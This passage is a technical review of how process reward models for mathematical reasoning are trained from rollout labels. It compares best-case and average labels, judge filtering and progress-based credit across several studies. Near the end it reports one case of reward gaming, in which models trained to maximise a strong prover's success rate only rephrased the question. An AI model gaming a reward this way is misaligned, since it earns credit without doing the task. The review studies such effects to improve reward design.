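A more direct remedy is to look at how each successful rollout reached the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses a language model to check each of these rollouts for a later line that explicitly corrects the step being labelled. A rollout with such a line counts as a failure for that step. The best-case label is then 1 only if at least one rollout succeeded without such a correction.

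The paper tests the method on human-labelled steps from PRM800K. Seven Qwen2.5 models produce the rollouts, and the judges have either 7 or 14 billion parameters. F1 combines precision and recall in one score from 0 to 1.

| Completer | Accuracy, no judge | Accuracy, 7B judge | F1, no judge | F1, 7B judge | F1, 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 0.730 |
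| Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.691 | 0.650 | 0.717 | 0.724 |
| Math-7B | 0.646 | 0.672 | 0.674 | 0.726 | 0.732 |
| Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.693 | 0.671 | 0.729 | 0.730 |
| 7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.682 | 0.521 | 0.685 | 0.709 |
| 14B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.678 | 0.551 | 0.687 | 0.677 |
| 32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.667 | 0.549 | 0.680 | 0.634 |

The three general-purpose models in the bottom rows had the lowest F1 without the judge and gained the most from it, perhaps because they repair faulty steps more often than the mathematics models do. A larger judge did not reliably help, and with the 32B completer it gave a clearly lower F1 than the small judge did.

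The judge can only change a label from 1 to 0, so it improves the labels only by catching faulty steps, and any sound step it rejects becomes a new false negative. If the F1 scores are for detecting faulty steps, the figures for the 7B-Instruct completer imply that the small judge correctly changed about 13% of the labels in the sample and wrongly changed about 6%. The method also misses faults that no later line mentions, so line D in the coat example would keep its label of 1.

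To deal with the remaining errors, especially false negatives, the paper uses the PRM to revise its own training labels. After a first round of training, the PRM rescores every step. If its score r differs from the current label by more than a threshold δ, r replaces the label. The PRM then trains on the revised labels, and the procedure repeats with δ at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. This can correct the label of a sound step whose rollouts all failed, if the PRM has learned that similar steps are usually fine.

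The main training set held 128,000 solutions with about a million steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct produced eight rollouts for each step. The paper scores its PRMs on ProcessBench, where F1 is the harmonic mean of how often a PRM finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts an error-free one. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average F1 was 30.4 with the raw best-case labels, 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after iterative relabelling.

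Most of the gain came from flawed solutions. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the share of first errors found rose from 21.5% to 41.9% and then to 55.2%, while the share of error-free solutions accepted went only from 77.8% to 79.8%. Fewer false negatives can help with flawed solutions too, because a PRM has to accept every step before the error to locate it.

For example, one problem in the paper asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101, and a solution wrongly treats 481 as prime (481 = 13 × 37). The PRM trained on raw labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. The judge's corrections lowered the score to 42.6, and relabelling lowered it to 35.8.

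Relabelling can entrench a PRM's mistakes, because the PRM learns from its own scores. The paper argues that the labels contain little noise after the judge's filtering, so when a label and a score strongly disagree, the label is more likely to be wrong. But in the PRM800K check, 31% of the filtered labels from the completer used in training still disagreed with the human labels. The benchmark results suggest that relabelling worked anyway, at least for models of this size.

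The benefit was smaller when the PRM chose the best of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%, but a majority vote among the eight answers reached 75.8%. Zhang and colleagues combined rollout labels with a model judge, and their PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with about twelve times as much training data.

### Early and late errors in SCAN

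Ding and colleagues studied where rollout labels go wrong before designing their method, SCAN. They ran several completers on the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, in which people had marked the first error, and sampled eight rollouts from every step. They took the first step with no successful rollout as the completer's estimate of where the first error was. An estimate that is too early means the completer failed from a sound step, and one that is too late means it succeeded from a faulty step.

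Early estimates were concentrated on questions that the completer rarely solved. Late estimates from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is better at correcting errors, were concentrated on questions it usually solved, while those from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct were spread more evenly. Questions that the completer usually solved also had the highest share of correct estimates. Wrong estimates on these questions were usually late, and short delays were more common than long ones.

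A falling repair rate would produce this delay. Suppose the completer succeeds 30% of the time from the faulty step, 10% from the next step and 2% from the one after that, because each step builds further on the mistake. With eight rollouts per step, the faulty step has only a 6% chance of being the first with no successful rollout. The chance is 41% for the next step and 46% for the one after.

These findings explain why SCAN labels steps only on questions that the completer usually solves, and why it uses graded labels for the two steps before the estimated error. Without these measures, the PRM quickly overfitted to wrong labels. When Ding and colleagues used no graded labels before the estimated error, the noise was severe, and using them for every earlier step added noise too.

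Their best PRM scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 of a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels scored 28.9. That is a fairer baseline than the 19.9 from which they report an improvement, which is the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct when prompted to judge solutions directly.

The PRMs trained on SCAN and human labels have nearly equal averages but make different mistakes. On the Olympiad-level part of the benchmark, SCAN's PRM found more of the errors but accepted only 47.8% of error-free solutions, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels. SCAN therefore seems to have reduced false positives more successfully than false negatives, at least on hard problems.

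### Models that routinely correct themselves

Long-reasoning models, also called thinking models, write extended solutions in which they check earlier work and change course. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures how often a model still gets the right answer after at least one detected failure in its reasoning. Thinking models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning.

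Liao and colleagues built a benchmark, LaBoR, to measure such recovery directly. It pairs 53 contest questions with faulty first steps, chosen because two smaller DeepSeek models failed to recover from them. Most of the models they tested scored between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points lower when they started from the faulty step instead of the bare question. The accuracy of the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did not drop. A difference of 3.7 points is only about two of the 53 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

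If a completer's true success rate is the same from a faulty step as from the bare question, its rollouts give no evidence of the fault. The average label then measures only how hard the question is, and the best-case label is 1 whenever the completer can solve the question within K attempts. Dividing the average label by the success rate on the bare question does not help, because the ratio is 1.

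Existing PRMs also reject solutions that contain corrected errors more often than error-free ones. Yang and colleagues tested PRMs on two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one without errors and one with intermediate errors that the model later fixed. A PRM from Zhang and colleagues accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones. Acceptance fell from 93% to 59% for Skywork's PRM and from 79% to 27% for Math-Shepherd's. Yang and colleagues counted every rejection as an error, but whether it is one depends on the PRM's purpose. A PRM meant to detect any faulty step should reject a solution that contains one.

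Yang and colleagues replaced rollouts with a reasoning model that judges each step, using the rule described earlier that a line repairing a mistake counts as correct. In a manual check, people accepted 96.3% of the judgements by OpenAI's o1 but only 66.8% of those by GPT-4o.

They trained one PRM on the judge's labels and another on best-case labels from eight rollouts per step, using the same solutions for both. The rollouts took about 23,000 hours on A100 GPUs. Each PRM then chose among 64 solutions to problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The PRM trained on the judge's labels reached an accuracy of 78.6%, and the one trained on best-case labels reached 76.0%. These solutions came from the same model that had produced the rollouts. When the solutions came from a LLaMA model, the gap was wider, at 51.8% against 43.6%.

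Rollout labels only partly explain why PRMs misjudge steps in long solutions. In the same study, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 99.4% of the correct steps in long solutions, but only 61.3% of the steps it accepted were correct. A PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K did almost as badly, with 96.3% and 64.0%. Both datasets consist of much shorter solutions, so training on either one doesn't prepare a PRM well for text in which correct and incorrect steps alternate.

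*The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a PRM on final answers alone, without rollouts. The PRM predicts the probability that each prefix contains an error. A weighted average of these predictions, with more weight on the higher ones, should be close to 1 if the final answer is wrong and close to 0 if it is right. Using only the highest prediction failed in preliminary tests because the PRM learned to evaluate only the complete solution and gave every earlier prefix a trivial score.

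The method uses no completer, so failed rollouts can't cause false negatives. But it assumes that a solution with the right answer contains no error. The 24 faulty physics solutions with right answers would violate this assumption, as would any solution that corrects itself. The main text therefore covers only reasoning without self-correction, and an appendix extends the method to reasoning that backtracks.

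### Whether a repairable error matters

All of this assumes that a label should show whether the step is correct, and a developer who cares only about the final answer can reject that assumption. Wang and colleagues define a good step as one that can lead to the right answer. By that definition, line B in the coat example is not mislabelled, because the completer can recover from it. Sun and colleagues also note that some errors marked by human annotators do little harm.

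Jeon and colleagues provide a case where success is the right thing to measure. Their method, UPTURN, trains a small network to decide where to cut off a failed solution so that the model can try again from there. The reward for a cut is the share of new endings that reach the right answer, which is an average label. Nobody checks whether the steps before the cut are correct, but a faulty step matters here only if it makes success less likely. The learned cuts, combined with a short user message at the cut, raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3% across four models and six mathematics benchmarks.

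The argument supports the average label much better than the best-case one, because a repairable error is harmless only if the model that continues the work will usually repair it. Liao and colleagues measured a large loss of accuracy after an altered first step, which should matter to someone who wants only the right answer. Yet with eight rollouts, the best-case label would often be 1 for both the original and the altered step.

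This also requires that nobody use the intermediate steps. A shopkeeper who checks line D to see how much the first price cut saved the buyer will find £25 instead of £20, even though the solution ends with the correct original price.

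## Experiments that compare best-case and average labels

At least five groups have trained PRMs on both best-case and average labels and compared the results. Two found average labels better, one found no substantial difference, and one found a small advantage for best-case labels. The fifth, Alibaba's Qwen team, found that the two kinds of label performed equally well before it filtered its data, and that best-case labels were clearly better afterward. All five groups worked on mathematics problems.

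### The Qwen team's first comparison

For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team collected about 500,000 questions with known answers and sampled six to eight solutions to each from models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. A completer of the corresponding size produced eight rollouts per step. The team trained three PRMs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, one on the best-case labels, one on the average labels and, for comparison, one on the human labels of PRM800K.

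Two tests then compared the PRMs. In best-of-8, each PRM chose one of eight solutions to each problem from seven benchmarks, scoring a solution by the product of its step scores. Average accuracy was 65.5% with best-case labels, 64.4% with average labels and 64.9% with human labels. A majority vote among the eight answers beat all three PRMs, at 66.2%. Better selection could have raised accuracy further, since at least one of the eight solutions was right for 74.7% of the problems.

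On ProcessBench, which tests finding the first error, best-case and average labels both gave an F1 of 40.2, and human labels gave 56.5. The two PRMs trained on rollout labels were within 0.6 points of each other on all four parts of the benchmark. Both scored about 77 on grade-school problems and between 18 and 20 on the two Olympiad-level parts. On one of these, OlympiadBench, they accepted fewer than 30% of the error-free solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels accepted 87%. Both rollout-trained PRMs had learned to give low scores to sound steps on hard problems. False negatives in the training data would cause this, and so would average labels that correctly record a low chance of success.

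### Rollouts, a model judge and human annotators

The Qwen team next labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once using rollouts and once using a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which read each solution step by step and stopped at the first error. The human labels again came from PRM800K.

| Source of labels | Samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on GSM8K part | F1 on Omni-MATH part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
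| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The three methods rank in the opposite order in best-of-8 from their order on ProcessBench. The evidence for the ProcessBench order is much stronger, because the methods differ by up to 16.4 points there but by only 1.0 point in best-of-8. About 0.7 of that point comes from Minerva Math alone, where the PRM trained on rollout labels solved 13 more of the 272 problems than the one trained on human labels.

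The human labels also differ from the others in more than their source. PRM800K covers only problems from MATH, and Wang and colleagues point out that its solutions came from GPT-4, so they differ from those that smaller open models write. Only the rollout and judge labels are for the same solutions.

Rollout labels gave the best F1 on GSM8K and the worst on the three harder parts. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that completers often fail on hard questions even when they start from sound steps.

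### Keeping the solutions on which two methods agree

The Qwen team then combined rollouts with the judge in a method they call consensus filtering. They kept a solution only if the first step with no successful rollout was also the first step that the judge rejected. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A PRM trained on these did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed.

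They repeated the comparison of best-case and average labels on a larger set of 3 million samples, of which the filter kept 1.5 million. Before filtering, the PRMs trained on the two kinds of labels performed similarly, which they attribute to noise that hid the differences between the labels. After filtering, both PRMs improved, but the one trained on best-case labels was clearly better on both tests.

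The team gives two reasons. First, whether a step is correct doesn't depend on what follows, so giving many correct steps labels below 1 makes it harder for a PRM to separate them from wrong steps. Second, eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of the success probability. The second reason only weakly supports the best-case label, which comes from the same eight rollouts and keeps less of their information.

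The first reason is sound if the PRM is meant to judge correctness, but the filter favors best-case labels for that purpose. It uses them to locate the first error from the rollouts, so it keeps only solutions whose best-case labels match the judge's verdict on every step up to and including that error. Average labels are also 0 at the error, but they range from 1/8 to 1 on the correct steps before it. If a completer has a 0.3 probability of success from a correct step that passes the filter, the best-case label is always 1 and the average label has a mean of 0.32.

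Filtering also changes the mix of questions. Suppose a solution has ten sound steps, the judge accepts all of them, and the completer has the same success probability p from each prefix. The filter keeps the solution only if all ten best-case labels are 1. With eight rollouts per step, the chance of this happening is 99% at p = 0.6, 55% at p = 0.3 and 0.4% at p = 0.1. The filter therefore discards most sound solutions to questions that the completer rarely solves.

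A filter can also work without a judge. *Athena* (2025), which trains PRMs for problems with images as well as text, checks whether a weak completer and a strong one agree. If both must agree, a step counts as good only when even the weak completer can reach the correct answer from it, and as bad only when even the strong one cannot. Like Math-Shepherd, *Athena* uses best-case labels because they are easy to train on.

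*GenPRM* (2025) later cited the Qwen result, without its condition, as evidence that best-case labels are better than average ones for PRMs. But *GenPRM* also found that many steps with at least one successful rollout were wrong, and it replaced the best-case rule with one that compares the share of rollouts that succeed after a step with the share that succeed before it.

The Qwen team's released PRMs use best-case labels and consensus filtering. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 67.6% in best-of-8 selection, 1.4 points above the majority vote. It scored slightly below the majority vote when it chose among 64 solutions on a partly different set of benchmarks (56.1% against 56.3%) and when a 72-billion-parameter solver generated the eight solutions (69.9% against 70.2%).

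### Raising the threshold

The Qwen team also varied the share of successful rollouts that a step needs to count as correct, from 1/8 to 7/8. A threshold of 1/8 is the best-case rule, because one success in eight rollouts is enough. Results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose. The team therefore recommends the best-case rule to developers who must rely on rollouts alone.

This experiment is easier to interpret than the comparison after filtering. The team ran it on the 3 million samples, and every version used labels of 0 or 1, so neither the filter nor a change of loss function can explain the trend. A higher threshold rejects more faulty steps but also more sound ones. A rule that requires seven successes in eight rejects a sound step with a success probability of 0.9 19% of the time. For this completer, the harm from rejecting sound steps apparently outweighed the benefit of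 rejecting faulty ones.

The result seems to conflict with that of Sun and colleagues, who reported that almost any cut-off on their ratio would label steps more accurately than the best-case rule. But their ratio adjusts for the difficulty of the question, unlike a fixed threshold on the raw share. The experiment also does not test the average label, because that label has no threshold.

### What best-of-N measures

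Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N results overstate how well PRMs judge steps, because best-of-N checks only the final answer. They examined by hand the steps of solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that had the right answer. A substantial share of these solutions contained errors, and the share grew with the difficulty of the problems.

A PRM that doesn't penalize such errors can do well in best-of-N. Being stricter doesn't lower a PRM's best-of-N accuracy as long as at least one candidate is correct throughout. But if every candidate with the right answer contains an error, a strict PRM may not rank these candidates above the ones with wrong answers.

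To measure how often PRMs miss these errors, the team used 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a correct answer but a faulty step. On the 259 from Omni-MATH, a PRM that the team had trained on Math-Shepherd's labels identified the error in 1.2% of cases, compared with 28.2% for the PRM trained on PRM800K and 56.0% for the team's released 7B model. In best-of-8, however, the first two PRMs scored almost the same, at 64.3% and 64.9%.

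An outcome reward model is another example of how weakly best-of-8 accuracy and ProcessBench F1 are related. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B reached 68.9% in best-of-8 and an F1 of 38.9 on ProcessBench. The team's PRM of the same size had about twice the F1, at 78.3, but its best-of-8 accuracy was only 0.4 points higher, at 69.3%.

Best-of-N results are "inflated" only if someone reads them as a measure of error detection. A developer who wants right answers still gets 65.9% accuracy by using the PRM. Rollout labels record whether a prefix leads to the right answer, so a PRM trained on them should be better at choosing answers than at locating errors.

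The team also found that several open PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. They see this as a drift from evaluating the process to evaluating the outcome. But a model that predicts success accurately should also give a wrong solution its lowest score at the end, because no later step can correct the answer. The pattern may therefore show that these PRMs learned to predict success, but it doesn't show that they ever evaluated steps and then lost the ability.

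### Combining step scores into one score

In best-of-N, a developer has to turn the step scores into one score per solution. If each step score is the probability that the step is correct, given that all earlier steps are, then the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. A score learned from average labels already takes the earlier steps into account, because it applies to the whole prefix. The Qwen team argues against multiplying such scores or taking their minimum, and considers the last score the natural one to use.

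An invented example shows what can go wrong. Solution A takes an unusual route that the solver finishes correctly but the completer seldom does. Solution B takes a familiar route and reaches a doubtful answer. The table gives the scores that perfectly trained PRMs would assign, with best-case labels from eight rollouts.

| Solution | Labels | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Last step | Minimum | Product |
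|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Average | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| B | Average | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| A | Best case | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| B | Best case | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Solution A is more likely to be right, as its last score indicates. With average labels, the minimum and the product both rank B higher, because they lower A's score for difficulties that the solver has already overcome. With best-case labels, both rank A higher, because nearly all the intermediate scores are close to 1 and the last score largely determines the ranking. The last score is the same under both labels, since the completer has nothing to add to a finished solution and so all its rollouts have the same result.

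The team tested the three ways of combining scores on several PRMs. These are some of their best-of-8 results, averaged over seven benchmarks:

| PRM | Source of labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd data | Rollouts | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
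| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | Human annotators | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and judge | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

For the last two PRMs, whose labels describe step correctness, the last score was the worst choice, as the argument implies. Among the PRMs trained on rollout labels, the last score was best for the Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd data, but not for the three PRMs from other developers. Even for the Qwen model, the last score had no advantage when the larger solver wrote the solutions (69.3 for the last score, 69.5 for the product and 69.4 for the minimum). The argument for the last score depends on the PRM estimating success probabilities accurately. A real PRM may misjudge the final answer, and then the earlier scores can add useful information.

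### Four other comparisons

Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between PRMs trained on best-case labels and those trained on average labels. They suggest that the best-case labels were already accurate enough. They used the minimum step score and a much weaker completer than the Qwen team's.

Luo and colleagues built a small test set from MATH problems and directly measured how often PRMs classified steps correctly. Two PRMs trained with the same cross-entropy loss reached 70.1% accuracy with average labels and 63.3% with best-case labels. A third PRM, which learned from pairs of alternative next steps, reached 64.2%.

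A different group, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), found a slight advantage for best-case labels in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, using 16 rollouts per step. They mainly propose a label between the two, but they also trained PRMs on best-case and average labels with the same loss. They generated solutions with a version of Mistral-7B and selected the one whose lowest step score was highest. With 64 candidates on MATH500, best-case labels led by 0.4 points for PRMs with 1 and 8 billion parameters and by 0.9 points for one with 3 billion. On GSM8K, the gaps were 0.2 points or less, and average labels led in one of three cases. Most of these gaps are smaller than the standard deviation over five runs.

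Zhang, Wang and colleagues also used the PRMs to improve the solvers. For each training question, a solver generated 16 solutions, a PRM ranked them, and the solver trained on the highest-ranked ones. On MATH, the Mistral solver scored 31.5% using the PRM trained on best-case labels and 30.4% using the one trained on average labels. The DeepSeek solver scored 43.8% and 42.8%, respectively. The paper reports that best-case labels were consistently better, but on GSM8K the DeepSeek solver scored 82.9% with average labels and 82.4% with best-case labels.

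In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) gave their model, BiRM, two outputs. One estimates whether the steps so far are correct and is trained on labels from the language model DeepSeek-V3. The other predicts success and is trained on eight rollouts per step. The final score is a weighted sum of the two. They compared best-case and average labels for the second output on two benchmarks, with two base models and 128 or 512 candidates. Average labels gave better results in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

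BiRM did nearly as well when its second output was trained without rollouts, using labels made by copying each solution's final result to all its steps. With the Qwen base model and 512 candidates on MATH-500, accuracy was 61.1% with these copied labels, 62.8% with best-case labels and 63.4% with average labels. With the Llama base model on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese exam questions, copied and average labels both gave 29.6%.

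| Study | Completer | K | Filtering | Loss | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LLemma-7B | 8 | None beyond removing duplicates | Cross-entropy | Best-of-N, minimum score | No substantial difference |
| Luo and colleagues | Fine-tuned Gemini Pro | 8 | Removed questions that were too hard or too easy | Cross-entropy for both | Step correctness | Average ahead by 6.8 points |
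| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Mistral or DeepSeek, 7B | 16 | None | Cross-entropy for both | Best-of-N, minimum score | Best case usually slightly ahead on MATH500 |
| Chen and colleagues | The solver itself | 8 | None | Squared error for both | Best-of-N, with a separate correctness output | Average ahead by 0.2 to 0.7 points |
| The Qwen team, first comparison | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 7B and 72B | 8 | None | Cross-entropy for best case, squared error for average | Best-of-8, product; ProcessBench | Best case ahead by 1.1 points; tie |
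| The Qwen team, after filtering | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 8 | Rollouts and judge agree on the error | Cross-entropy for best case, squared error for average | Best-of-8; ProcessBench | Best case clearly ahead on both |

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. Apart from Luo and colleagues' test and the Qwen team's filtered data, the differences are mostly around one percentage point or less, and one point on MATH500 is only five problems.

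The loss function is a possible confound in the Qwen study, because the team changed it together with the label. In theory, the same scores minimize cross-entropy and squared error, but the two losses can produce different models in practice. Suppose a PRM uses a sigmoid to turn an internal value into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.02 and the label is 0.9, the gradient with respect to the internal value is about 25 times smaller with squared error than with cross-entropy. A PRM trained with squared error can therefore be slow to correct confident mistakes.

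Average labels do not require squared error. Ma and colleagues, for example, train on them with cross-entropy. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues used regression to train PRMs to output a score, best-of-N accuracy fell, and the drop on MATH was marked. Their regression set-up also split each solution into separate training examples, so the loss may not be the only cause.

Still, the loss can't explain the whole pattern. Before filtering, the Qwen team's PRMs also had different losses, yet they tied on ProcessBench. Luo and colleagues used cross-entropy for both labels, as did Zhang, Wang and colleagues, but the two groups' results point in opposite directions.

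The difficulty of the questions may matter more. A step with one success in eight rollouts gets a best-case label of 1 and an average label of 0.125. If the question is fairly easy, the completer might succeed 70% of the time from a sound step and 10% from a faulty one. One success in eight is then about 300 times as likely from the faulty step, so the low average label is the better guide to correctness. If the question is hard and the rates are 20% and 2%, one success in eight is 2.4 times as likely from the sound step, so the best-case label is the better guide.

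This would help explain why average labels did well for Luo and colleagues, who had removed the questions their model never solved, but only partly, because they kept questions it solved very rarely. It also fits the results of Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Their Mistral solver solves 78% of GSM8K problems in one attempt but only 29% of MATH500 problems, and the advantage of best-case labels was more consistent on MATH500.

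How step scores are combined could also favour best-case labels in best-of-N. The Qwen team used the product, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the minimum. Both methods can penalise a good solution for a difficult start if the PRM learned from average labels, as in the example of solutions A and B. For a finished solution, BiRM's formula uses the predicted success at the last step, where the two labels agree, and best-case labels had no advantage with that formula. However, Wang and colleagues used the minimum and saw no substantial difference. A direct test would compare PRMs trained on each label under all three ways of combining scores.

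### Whether best-case labels win by approximating correctness

The Qwen team attributes the success of best-case labels to their closeness to step correctness, which also has only two values. If so, best-case labels should do best in tests of step correctness even without a filter, but they tied with average labels on ProcessBench in the team's first comparison and lost to them by 6.8 points in the test by Luo and colleagues. The small advantages of best-case labels without filtering came in best-of-N tests, which check final answers, and in training solvers to produce right answers.

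The threshold experiment offers limited support for the explanation. Among labels that must be 0 or 1, the best-case rule gave the best error detection for the Qwen completer. This doesn't show that rounding every positive share up to 1 is better than keeping the share.

If best-case labels help mainly as a proxy for correctness, they should add less when a separate output already judges correctness. BiRM has such an output, and average labels did perform better than best-case labels there. This evidence is indirect, however, and the margins Chen and colleagues report are too small to settle the question.

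ProcessBench also requires a yes-or-no verdict on each step, so the result depends on the cut-off score below which a step counts as wrong. A PRM trained on average labels should give a sound step a score of about 0.3 if the completer succeeds from it 30% of the time. A cut-off of 0.5 would reject that step, but a cut-off of 0.1 would accept it. Best-case labels produce scores closer to 0 and 1, so the cut-off matters less. A fair comparison would choose the cut-off separately for each PRM, using data outside the test.

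After consensus filtering, best-case labels closely match step correctness because the judge has confirmed them. They are identical to the judge's own labels for the same solutions, so the comparison after filtering is between a judge's verdicts and success rates. The rollouts affect the winning best-case labels only through the choice of which solutions to keep.

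## Labels between the average and the best case

A developer can adjust how optimistic a label is between the average and the best case. One way is to change the number of tries, K, in the best-case label, whose expected value is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance that a single try succeeds. Another is to change the strength of the completer. A third is to keep the same rollouts but combine their results with a formula that gives successes extra weight.

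### Credit for the change a step makes

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, studied the first two settings at a time when PRMs trained on rollout labels had brought little benefit. As rewards in reinforcement learning, these PRMs improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2%. Setlur and colleagues argued that such PRMs score the wrong quantity, because the success probability after a step depends not only on the step but also on how promising the solution already was. In one of their examples, one step lowers the success probability by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20. A beam search that ranks prefixes by success probability keeps the first step and drops the second, because the first followed a more promising prefix.

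They therefore give a step credit for the change it makes in a completer's success rate, and they call this completer the *prover*. The full score of a step is

Q + αA,

where Q is the success probability of the base model (the model that writes the solutions), A is the prover's success rate after the step minus its rate before the step, and α is a weight. In reinforcement learning such a difference is called an advantage, so a model trained to predict A is a *process advantage verifier* (PAV).

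The prover should differ from the base model. In reinforcement learning, rewarding changes in the base model's own success rate leads to the same updates as rewarding only the final answer. If the base model nearly always fails, these changes are also close to zero. A very strong prover's success rate also barely changes, since it succeeds both before and after almost any step. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a strong prover's success rate instead of the change in it, the trained models only rephrased the question. This earned a high reward because the prover could still solve the rephrased problem.

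### How the number of tries changes the credit

One way to build a prover is to give the base model K tries from each prefix and count a success if any of them is right. If a step changes the base model's success probability from p to p′, its credit under this best-of-K prover is

[1 − (1 − p′)^K] − [1 − (1 − p)^K] = (1 − p)^K − (1 − p′)^K.

If p and p′ are above zero, both terms on the right shrink to zero as the number of tries, K, grows. The credit for a step therefore also shrinks to zero, unless the step creates or removes a true dead end.

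For a small change Δ in p, the credit is about K(1 − p)^(K−1) × Δ. When p is small, the multiplier K(1 − p)^(K−1) is largest at about K = 1/p, where it is slightly more than K/e, or about 0.37K. A best-of-K prover therefore spreads the credits of different steps apart in proportion to K, and their variance grows in proportion to K². Setlur and colleagues similarly prove that when success probabilities are of order 1/K, the best-of-K prover improves the separation of steps by at least a factor of order K², while its agreement with the base model's own credits worsens by at most a factor of order K.

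The table gives the credit for two invented steps, one on a hard question and one on an easier question.

| Tries, K | Step that raises p from 0.05 to 0.10 | Step that raises p from 0.30 to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.158 | 0.215 |
| 16 | 0.255 | 0.003 |
| 32 | 0.159 | 0.000 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

With K = 16 tries, the small improvement on the hard question gets more than 70 times as much credit as the large improvement on the easier one, and no single K suits both questions.

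When several tries are allowed, committing to a step can also lower the average success rate. Suppose half of the possible next steps have a success probability of 0 and the other half have 0.2, so that p is 0.1 before the step. With one try, the average credit is zero. With four tries, the success rate is 0.34 before the step and 0.30 on average after it. The rate drops because the four tries from the earlier prefix can take different next steps, while those from the later prefix all share the same one.

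### Choosing a prover in practice

Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH and ran beam searches with the combined score. For the 2B model, they compared best-of-K provers with K from 1 to 32, and best-of-4 gave the highest accuracy at every beam size. The formula for small changes suggests why a moderate K can work best. Four tries enlarge differences between prefixes when p is below 0.37, while 32 tries enlarge them only when p is below about 0.11 and nearly erase them on easier questions.

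They also used the three models as provers for one another. The best prover for the 2B model was the 9B model, and the best for the 9B model was the 27B model. But for the 27B model, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself. A weaker model can be a useful prover because it fails from some steps where a stronger one would still succeed, and those failures help distinguish better steps from worse ones.

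A best-of-K prover gives more optimistic labels than the base model but always ranks two prefixes in the same order, whereas a different model can reverse the order. In the coat example, if the completer can divide by decimals but the base model can't, the completer's credit would steer the base model towards line C, which it cannot finish. Setlur and colleagues therefore look for provers that separate the base model's steps well without disagreeing too much with the base model about which are better.

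With best-of-4 provers, beam search was more than 8% more accurate than picking the best complete solution with an outcome reward model. The paper's summary gives a 1.5 to 5 times gain in compute efficiency, but its results section gives 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest. Part of this gain comes from beam search itself. Beam search with PAVs was 8 times as efficient as beam search guided by success probability alone, a comparison that better isolates the contribution of progress credit.

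In reinforcement learning, adding PAV rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and reached a given accuracy with about a sixth of the training. The 2B model was the best prover for both the 2B and the 9B base models, even though the models in training soon overtook it. After training on outcome rewards alone, the 2B model solved fewer problems than before reinforcement learning when given 64 or more tries per problem. The model trained with PAVs solved more than the outcome-trained one at every number of tries up to 128. Setlur and colleagues had no automatic way to choose a prover, or to replace it as the base model improved.

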